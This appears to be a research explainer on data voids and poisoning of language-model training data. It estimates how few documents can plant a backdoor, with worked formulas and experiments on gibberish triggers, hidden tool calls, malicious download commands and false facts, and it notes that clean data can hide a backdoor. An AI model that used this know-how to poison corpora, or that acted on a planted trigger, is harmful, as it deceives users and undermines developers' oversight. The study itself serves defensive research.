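# Data voids in language model training: how an attacker can cheaply dominate a small topic

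## What a data void is, and three ways to count an attacker's share

A data void is a subject or search phrase on which little or no reliable text exists, so whoever writes about it first supplies most of the text. The idea comes from the study of search engines, but it also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they acquire most of their knowledge from text that developers collect mainly from the open web. Anyone can publish on the web and so try to place text in that collection. One person's pages will be a tiny fraction of the whole collection, but they may be nearly all the text available about a village, a rare surname or a previously unused product name.

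How strong an attacker looks depends on whether we divide the attacker's text by all the text in the collection or only by the text on the subject under attack.

### Data voids in search engines

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in May 2018. His co-author danah boyd later described its origins in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024). In 2016 she was reading forums where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used, while Golebiewski was watching conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers develop similar techniques on Bing. Companies had long picked unusual brand names so that they could dominate the search results for them. The newcomers instead built many pages around a term, so that a curious person who searched for it would keep finding more.

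*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how unevenly text is spread across search terms. Many phrases fall between "basketball", which has a practically endless number of pages, and a random string of letters, which has none. These phrases have only a few pages each, but a search engine still tries to return something for them. One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas locality of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Someone who wrote new pages containing the name and did a little search engine optimisation (adjusting pages so that they rank higher) could have reached that first page with relative ease, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

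Most data voids do no harm because nobody searches for them. How many there are depends on how strictly one defines "reliable". *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found up to 50 times as many results pages that met a definition of a data void as Google had marked with low-quality warnings. Harm starts when something prompts people to search for the phrase. In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a town that hardly anyone had searched for before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town's name to "Antifa", the loose left-wing movement. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search engines cut the headline off before the attribution.

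A rare personal name can also create a data void. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues reconstructed the search results for Nellie Ohr, whose name surfaced in mid-2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump and Russia. Pages attacking the investigation filled the results first. Pages debunking the theory climbed later, and the two groups traded places in the ranking for about two years before it settled.

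In 2019 Golebiewski and boyd published an expanded edition of their report, which sorts voids into five kinds. Breaking-news voids, like the one around Sutherland Springs, close once reporters catch up. Outdated terms are ones that people still search for after writers have stopped using them. Fragmented concepts are near-synonyms that lead to separate bodies of text. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), which restates the scheme, gives the example of a 2018 scandal for which "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially returned different clusters of pages. Problematic queries, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", carry a loaded premise that reputable writers may not address in those words. Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators coin, surround with their own pages, and then push into public conversation.

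The usual example of a strategic new term is "crisis actor". EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *The spike and the long tail*, trace its career. It originally meant a performer who plays a victim in an emergency drill. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, conspiracy theorists applied it to real victims in order to claim that the event was staged. Searches for it stayed low for years. Then in February 2018 CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting whom conspiracy theorists had accused of being one, and searches surged. According to the passage of the 2019 report that appears in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), people who looked the phrase up found conspiratorial pages that had been accumulating for years, since major news outlets had not been using it. (The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, in its summary of the same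 report, has forum members coining the phrase; on EC and colleagues' history they took over an existing one.)

The categories overlap. In 2018 Golebiewski and boyd classed "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, while later summaries list it as a strategic new term. The man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015 wrote that a search for that phrase had led him to white supremacist sites. Both labels fit, because hardly anyone outside white supremacist circles made web pages with that wording. News coverage of the murders diversified the search results, and white nationalists switched to a new phrase.

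Of the five kinds, the strategic new term is most like the invented trigger phrases that researchers plant in language models. In both cases the attacker picks a phrase that nobody else uses, so there is no competing text at first. But a manipulator of search results needs the phrase to spread, and as it does, it attracts journalists and fact-checkers whose pages fill the void. Someone who plants a trigger in a model can keep it secret, so nobody knows to write corrections.

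The amount of text also matters more in training a language model than in search. In 2004 a company challenged search-optimisation consultants to take the top Google result for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had appeared nowhere on the web. According to Nieman Lab, consultants flooded the web with the phrase, but the blogger Anil Dash beat them all with one post that his readers linked to. A search engine ranks pages, so a single well-linked page can win. Training has no top place to win, and each document that gets into the collection adjusts the model a little.

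### From web page to pretraining corpus

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, and the text developers use for it is called the pretraining corpus. Collecting that text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it reaches. The Common Crawl Foundation publishes large crawls for anyone to use. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the foundation's crawls, so the crawls do include recent pages.

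Most of what a crawler copies never reaches a model, because automatic filters discard duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that look like spam or boilerplate. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a German-first model small enough for a phone, reports counts for one crawl that started with 2.30 billion documents. The language filter left 19.2 million, and about one in ten of those, 1.87 million, remained by the end.

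Developers then mix the surviving web pages with other material. The pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with a documented recipe, contains 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. A token is the unit of text that a model processes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable in that context. This happens trillions of times. Olmo 3 then goes through two shorter stages, one on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and one on long documents. In post-training, developers use instructions, worked examples and preferences to turn the text predictor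 into an assistant.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means placing text in training data to change what the trained model says or does. The simplest kind plants a false statement about a subject to mislead every user who asks about it. A backdoor is narrower. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines it as undesirable behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular trigger. For example, a phrase in the prompt might cause a model to output gibberish or comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

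The difference between the two shrinks when the subject is rare enough. If an attacker writes nearly everything a corpus contains on an obscure name, that name works rather like a trigger, because only prompts that contain it draw on the attacker's text. The attacker has less control over who types it, though.

Neither kind of attack works unless the crawler collects the text and the filters keep it. The inclusion probability is the chance that a text the attacker tries to place on the web ends up in the final corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to estimate this probability for one route, public discussion pages.

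### Corpus share, poison count and topic share

Suppose a finished corpus contains N documents. An attacker wrote k of them, all on one topic. The m documents that other people wrote on the same topic are the clean documents.

Corpus share is the attacker's fraction of the whole corpus, k/N. Studies of pretraining poisoning long measured the attacker's resources this way. Souly and colleagues cite one that assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, and they object that for large models even small percentages require an unrealistic amount of text. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, 0.1% is 10 million documents.

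The poison count is k itself. Souly and colleagues argue for this measure because 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested.

Topic share is the attacker's fraction of the documents on the topic:

s = k / (k + m)

To find how many documents an attacker needs for a given topic share, multiply both sides by (k + m), which gives sk + sm = k. Move the terms in k to one side, so that sm = k(1 − s), and divide:

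k = s·m / (1 − s)

The number of documents an attacker needs depends on how much other people have written about the topic, not on N, so the rest of the corpus could double without changing it. The factor s/(1 − s) is the odds that correspond to the share s. To make up half of a topic, the attacker needs as many documents as everyone else has written about it. A 90% share takes nine times as many, and a 99% share takes ninety-nine times as many.

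Take a corpus of 10 billion documents, more than four times the number of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, and an attacker with 250 documents in it. The corpus share is 250 divided by 10 billion, or 0.0000025%, whatever the documents are about. The topic share varies enormously:

| Clean documents on the topic (m) | Topic share of 250 attacker documents | Attacker documents needed for 50% | Attacker documents needed for 90% |
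|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 86% | 40 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 |

For a phrase that the attacker has invented, m is zero and a single document gives a topic share of 100%.

k is independent of N only if m does not grow with the corpus. When developers enlarge a corpus by adding more of the same kind of web text, the number of documents on an ordinary topic grows too. If the clean documents on a topic are a constant fraction f of the corpus, then m = fN and k = s·f·N/(1 − s), so the number of documents the attacker needs grows in proportion to the corpus. Counting by percentage is sound for topics like that. In a data void, m stays small however much of the web the crawler covers, because few pages on the topic exist.

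All three measures refer to documents in the finished corpus, after filtering, so an attacker whose documents each have probability p of being included must publish about k/p of them to end up with k. If the filters remove clean documents on the topic at the same rate, the attacker's share of the topic stays the same as on the open web and only the poison count falls. If they reject the attacker's pages more often than other people's, both fall. Filters can also help the attacker if the few honest pages on an obscure subject are short, badly formatted or in an unusual dialect and the attacker's are not.

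What counts as a document on the topic is also somewhat arbitrary. A long article and a passing mention each add one to m, though the model can learn much more from the article. One can count tokens instead, using a formula of the same form.

### Why the text on a topic matters most, and where the picture is too simple

The case for topic share rests on how prediction works. Imagine a model that did nothing except record frequencies. After a context c it would give the next token w the probability

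P(w | c) = n(c, w) / n(c)

where n(c) is the number of times that c occurs in the corpus and n(c, w) is the number of times that w follows it. Guerra and colleagues illustrate a data void with an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa. If the context is a sentence that begins with "Ulvexa", only documents that contain that word add anything to either number. Billions of pages about football and tax law appear in neither. If every document on Ulvexa completed the sentence once, and the attacker had written 86% of them with the same completion, that completion would get a probability of 86%.

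A real model has far too few parameters to store every context separately, as a table of frequencies would, so pages with similar content adjust many of the same parameters. A page that calls Ulvexa a supplement connects it with everything in the corpus about supplements. That may make a planted claim of a miracle cure less probable, since the model has trained on a lot of sceptical text about such claims. It may also make a planted claim more fluent, by supplying plausible dosages and side effects that the attacker never wrote. In both cases the attacker competes with more than the clean documents on the exact topic, and m understates or overstates the resistance by an amount that can't be calculated from the formula.

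Repetition also affects how much influence pages have on a model. Forty pages that copy one another carry less information than forty independent ones, and deduplication may reduce them to a single page before training begins. But a page that developers deliberately include several times has more influence than it would if included once. A model probably learns a claim better from documents that state it five times in varied wording than from documents that mention it once.

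The most serious difficulty is that a model may not learn something that appears only a few times in its training data, even when nothing there contradicts it. This can happen even with an invented phrase, where the attacker's share of the topic is 100% from the first document. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded reliably with 250. If clean text did not contain their trigger, the topic share was 100% in both cases and only the number of poisoned documents differed. So an attacker needs enough documents for the model to learn from as well as a large share of the topic. The number needed probably depends on what the attacker is planting, and a threshold for producing gibberish after a trigger may not hold for a false statement about a person or a medicine.

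Finally, many chatbots use retrieval, looking up web pages while composing an answer, so a data void can affect their answers without affecting their training. Guerra and colleagues study only this route and exclude poisoned training data from their attacker's options. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tried to tell the two routes apart after reports that chatbots were repeating claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites. They found few references to the network and attributed them mainly to searches on thinly covered subjects, but with 13 prompts and no access to the training data, they could not exclude other explanations. A planted claim in an answer is therefore weak evidence of a poisoned corpus, unless someone has switched retrieval off or can inspect the corpus.

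## An invented trigger phrase: 250 documents in corpora of every tested size

If the attacker invents the phrase, they have written everything on the topic from the first document. The open question is how many documents a model needs before it learns what the attacker intends to teach it, and whether that number grows with the size of the corpus.

When researchers made the corpus more than forty times larger, the number of documents needed to teach a model one simple behaviour, producing gibberish after the phrase, stayed about the same. Harder behaviours can take far more documents, and the published pretraining experiments don't show whether the number for the hardest ones stays constant as the corpus grows.

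### When researchers counted in percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran what they describe as the first test of whether an attacker can compromise a model during pretraining. Their attacker controlled 0.1% of the corpus. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into chatbots using two common post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates example answers) and direct preference optimisation (in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers).

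The researchers tried four attacks. A denial-of-service backdoor makes the model answer with gibberish when the trigger appears. Context extraction makes it repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. A jailbreaking backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. Belief manipulation has no trigger. It biases the model's answers to anyone who asks it to compare, say, two brands of printer or the areas of two American states.

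Three of these attacks survived post-training. With the trigger present, the denial-of-service models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. In models above one billion parameters, context extraction leaked more text than a handcrafted prompt did. The models with manipulated beliefs favoured the planted side in both product and factual comparisons. Jailbreaking failed, because the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones after safety training. However, their replies to triggered prompts often became incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining may not have been capable enough to learn a more complicated response.

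They then lowered the poisoning rate for the denial-of-service attack in tenfold steps. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether poisoning a corpus ten times larger would take ten million tokens or the same one million.

### Seventy-two models with a fixed number of poisoned documents

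Souly and colleagues separated the two possibilities by fixing the number of poisoned documents while varying the corpus size. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 study of how to get the best model from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each of the eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random positions. They ran each test three times, training 72 models in total.

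The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger, which the researchers could measure in a pretrained model without any post-training. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, token by token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_T are the probabilities of the T tokens in a text, each given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) )

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50, because the text is noticeably degraded at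 that point.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded on every model with 250. The table shows the four main corpus sizes. The middle columns are based on the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens for 250 documents. The last column comes from the training curves in a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work.

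| Model parameters | Training tokens | Corpus share of 250 documents | Size of a 0.1% attack relative to 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29 times | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95 times | 400–500 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330 times | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620 times | 400–500 |

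The same 250 documents had a stronger effect on the largest model than on the smallest, although the largest should have needed about 22 times as many if success depended on corpus share. An attacker who had planned to poison 0.1% of the largest corpus would have written 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, although the smallest model lagged behind the larger ones. With 250 poisoned documents, its perplexity began to rise about three quarters of the way through training, compared with a little over halfway for the 7-billion and 13-billion models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes nearly overlap. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after processing roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. Halving or doubling the smallest model's corpus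 made little difference to the number it needed. So 250 is not a precise threshold, and larger models may need slightly fewer documents.

When we convert Zhang and colleagues' 2024 results from percentages to amounts, they are compatible with an attack needing a fixed amount of poisoned text. They found a clear effect at one million tokens but not at 100,000. Souly and colleagues found one at 420,000 tokens but not at about 168,000, the length of 100 documents. The agreement is only rough, because the two sets of experiments used different kinds of poisoned document and the earlier one measured success after post-training.

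### A second behaviour, and poisoning during fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. This is a more demanding test than producing gibberish, because the model has to keep writing meaningful text. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and mixed in text that taught the model to switch. The attack success rate was the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model switched language.

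They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. They also started from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through Pythia's training, with the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Four batches of fully poisoned text gave a high success rate each time, even though the model had processed very different amounts of clean text by then.

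A batch is the group of texts that a model processes before its parameters are updated once. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 texts, so four entirely poisoned batches contain about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250. Part of the difference may come from concentrating the poison, because the model needed more poisoned texts in total when they made up a larger fraction of each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. A hundred poisoned texts contribute to only one update if they share a batch, but to a hundred if each is in a different batch. If the suggestion is right, the number of poisoned texts matters partly because it affects how many updates include poison. The distinction probably matters little for text planted on the web, which would be thinly scattered through a large corpus.

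The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

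The count did grow very slightly with the fine-tuning dataset. For the GPT-3.5 runs, the researchers fitted the formula

A = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where A is the attack success rate as a fraction, n is the number of examples in the dataset and k is the number of poisoned ones. To find the k needed for a given success rate, take logarithms of both sides, which gives ln(1/A) = 0.9^k · ln(n/2). Taking logarithms again and rearranging gives

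k = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/A) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the dataset appears only inside a double logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises k by about five poisoned examples, whatever the target success rate. The formula fitted to the Llama runs gives an increase between three and four. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit equally well over the range they tested, so these numbers are weak evidence about much larger datasets.

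Changing the training settings had a much larger effect. In the GPT-3.5 runs with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The number needed may stay nearly constant as the data grows, but it could be different for a developer who uses different training settings.

### What happens when training continues

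A backdoor learned during pretraining has to survive later training. When Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate declined slowly. The rate of decline varied with how the poison had been mixed in, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about the cause. In one run, phrases similar to the trigger had also sometimes produced German output. Further clean training soon corrected this, which made the backdoor harder to notice even as it weakened.

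The order of the data mattered more in fine-tuning. When Llama was fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. The researchers took models that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5, 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

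Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survives post-training, which may seem to conflict with this result. The backdoor may have survived because their post-training taught the models to be helpful and harmless but included nothing aimed at sudden gibberish. It did include safety examples that trained the models not to comply with harmful requests, and the jailbreaking backdoor was the one that disappeared. If this explanation is right, a planted behaviour is most likely to last when the developer has no reason to train against it. Neither team tested the explanation directly. Souly and colleagues also did not put their 250-document gibberish models through realistic post-training, so they showed that the behaviour enters a pretrained model but not that it would reach users of a finished chatbot.

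### Harder behaviours

Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model, because the model only has to abandon its normal predictions. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, notes a similar pattern across earlier work, where small numbers of poisoned examples, often below 1% of the data, tend to determine whether an attack succeeds. But the number needed depends on the behaviour being taught.

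*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The planted behaviour was a hidden tool call, an instruction that an AI agent sends to other software without the user's knowledge. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the dataset, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more. As in the earlier experiments, the poisoned fraction did not predict success. However, the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama and GPT-3.5 runs. These runs are therefore a much weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the clean data grows.

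At least in this setting, clean examples did little to prevent the backdoor and helped to hide it. When they were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. With too little clean data, the behaviour tended to spread to ordinary prompts, where a developer could easily notice it.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The post-training was clean and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. The planted behaviour was to issue a command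 that would download and run an attacker's program.

They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, like the invented phrases discussed so far. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the malicious command. These are the results at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, for the more effective of the two kinds of poisoned document they tried:

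| Model parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

In single attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command 1.8% of the time for the rare string and 50.9% for the file path. Clean models never produced it. The rare-string figures varied a lot between repetitions, ranging from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the largest model.

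Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates for the rare string. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command on 1.4% of prompts. At 0.01%, with twenty times as much poison, it did so on 0.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise, because they ran each of these lower rates only once. The comparable run at 0.1% gave 20.0%.

The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments. About that much text reliably made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish, but it barely affected this agent's behaviour. A 0.1% share of the same corpus is 200 times as much text, or about 500,000 documents, and even then the rare string worked on only a minority of prompts. So a phrase with no competing text can still be a poor trigger for a complex behaviour, at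 least in models of this size. Like the 2024 experiment, this one can't show whether the necessary amount of text would grow with the corpus, because all three models trained on the same amount of data.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but objects that it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic's summary is also cautious about extending the result to larger models and more harmful behaviours. It adds that attackers were already limited less by the number of documents than by the difficulty of getting any of them into a training corpus, which Graf and colleagues investigate.

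Models trained on larger corpora might need more poisoned documents or fewer. The largest corpus in the gibberish experiments had 260 billion tokens, and the pretraining mix for Olmo 3 is about 23 times as large. If the required number rises very slowly with scale, the experiments could have missed the increase. But larger models learned the agent backdoor better from the same poisoned text, so they might need fewer documents to learn complicated behaviours.

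### Why the count might stay constant

One explanation is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. In a model that only recorded how often words follow a phrase, text without the trigger would not change the predictions after it, and something similar may happen when a real model trains. Each poisoned document slightly adjusts the parameters to make gibberish more probable after the trigger. If clean documents hardly affect those parameters, the adjustments add up however many clean documents come between them. With 250 poisoned documents, there was on average one for every billion tokens in the largest model's training text and one for every 24 million in the smallest corpus.

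The lack of competing documents could explain why an attacker doesn't need more documents in a larger corpus, but the need for a hundred or more must come from how gradually a neural network learns.

The effect of further training complicates this explanation. Clean text slowly weakened the Pythia backdoor, and German questions with English answers weakened it quickly. Clean documents can therefore weaken a planted behaviour without containing its trigger, probably because they adjust some of the same parameters. This effect could make the number of poisoned documents needed grow with the corpus unless something offsets it.

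Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could compensate for the greater amount of clean text. In their main comparison, model and corpus grew together, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs on half and double the usual data are more informative because they keep the model the same. They suggest that extra clean text has little effect, but they cover only a fourfold range. The fine-tuning runs cover a hundredfold range with a fixed model, and the number of poisoned examples needed grew by only a few.

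Even those runs are weaker evidence about competition than they seem, because the clean data the researchers greatly increased was harmless instructions, which had little to do with the planted behaviour. The clean examples closest to the poison in the Llama runs were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and the researchers always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples.

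A theoretical paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), helps only a little. It analyses how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls a fraction π of the data used to train a single artificial neuron, a model simple enough to solve exactly. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so a hundredfold cut in the poisoned fraction requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. Networks that learn features showed the same advantage in experiments on synthetic data and small images.

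Seddik and Seddik's analysis explains why small fractions of poisoned data can be more dangerous than simpler theories suggest, but not why 250 documents worked in every corpus. They describe a trade-off between the poisoned fraction and the trigger's strength as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count. For a fixed phrase, though, the strength stays the same, so their formula still requires a fixed fraction of the data, which means more poisoned examples in a larger dataset.

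Corpus share does matter for poison that has no trigger and does general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on ordinary text rises when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupted. The increase roughly followed a power law, C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. This fits the idea of competition, since an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to work against all of its clean text. But the study did not measure backdoors, and it used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor experiments, so it does not establish that competition explains the difference between the two kinds of poison.

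Hu and colleagues found that a file-path trigger, which can occur in ordinary text, worked far better than a rare string that does not. This may not count against the idea, because the difference could come from the prompts rather than the triggers. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading and running a program is a natural response. The rare string appeared beside unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything.

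None of these experiments varied the number of clean documents that contain the trigger phrase. A direct test would vary only that number and keep the model, the corpus size and the poisoned documents the same. If an attacker needs few poisoned documents because few clean ones compete with them, the attacker should need more as clean documents containing the phrase are added.

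## Rare facts and well-known facts: which are easier to overwrite

An attacker who invents a phrase faces no competing documents, but most facts worth falsifying already appear in documents that other people wrote. If those clean documents make a fact harder to overwrite, an attacker should need fewer planted documents to teach a model a false claim about an obscure company than about a famous one.

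Most of the evidence indicates that rare facts are easier to overwrite, though well-known facts seem less protected than one would expect from the number of documents about them. When researchers fine-tuned models on the same number of false examples, errors about obscure topics rose about 1.5 times as much as errors about famous ones. Models also learned to contradict very well-known facts when false statements outnumbered true ones in the new training data.

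### Earlier work on small groups and rare concepts

Early poisoning studies dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and often assumed that the attacker controlled 10% or 20% of the training data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker with a narrower goal, making a classifier misclassify one group of similar inputs without affecting the rest. With 126 poisoned examples, they produced a 74% error rate on one group of pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, while accuracy on other pictures stayed about the same.

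They also proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can stop such attacks on classifiers that decide locally. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, takes a vote among the training examples most similar to a new input. An attacker who supplies most of the examples in one neighbourhood, the equivalent of a large topic share, wins the vote there however large the rest of the dataset is. Neural networks decide less locally, and factors other than a group's size could matter too. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups within Adult, a standard dataset of census records, varied widely in how easily an attacker could corrupt them.

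*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to image generators, which learn from captioned pictures. More than 92% of the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million images, each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the collection. The paper argues that an attacker who wants to corrupt one concept only has to offset the clean images of that concept and of closely related ones. In its experiments, 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pictures could make a generator draw the wrong thing for a word such as "dog". Fewer than 100 pictures optimised for the purpose were enough to control what the generator Stable Diffusion XL drew for a prompt.

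These numbers are far below a majority. "Dog" appears with about 600,000 images, or 0.1% of the collection, so 1,000 mislabelled ones would be less than 0.2% of the images for that word. So few may be enough partly because Shan and colleagues also attacked existing models during updates on newly collected data, where fewer clean images compete directly with the poisoned ones. They also point out that ordinary pictures of dogs vary in caption, composition and content, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while an attacker can design poisoned pictures whose effects add up.

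Language models have trouble learning rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), found that models answer questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents concern the relevant fact. Chang and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), inserted new facts during training and found that the model assigned each fact a higher probability after processing it, but that this gain faded as training went on. A rare fact may therefore fade before its next mention. False statements presumably fade too, so an attacker has to repeat them, but they may have little to displace if the true fact is rare.

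### Changing one detail

In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) compared attacks on rare and well-known facts. Their "poison pill" is a text that is accurate except for one detail, which is changed in the same way in every copy. For example, a poison pill might give Nvidia's founding year as 1990 instead of 1993. Other versions move the headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento, or replace the founder Jensen Huang with Lisa Su.

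The researchers chose ten pairs of topics, each with one famous and one obscure member from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They sorted the topics by how often people searched for them on Google and opened their Wikipedia pages. They altered articles about each topic, produced polished, shortened and expanded versions, and converted these into questions and answers. They used the results to fine-tune existing chatbots, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

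They asked each model repeatedly about the altered detail and calculated

ΔE = (wrong answers / all answers) − E₀

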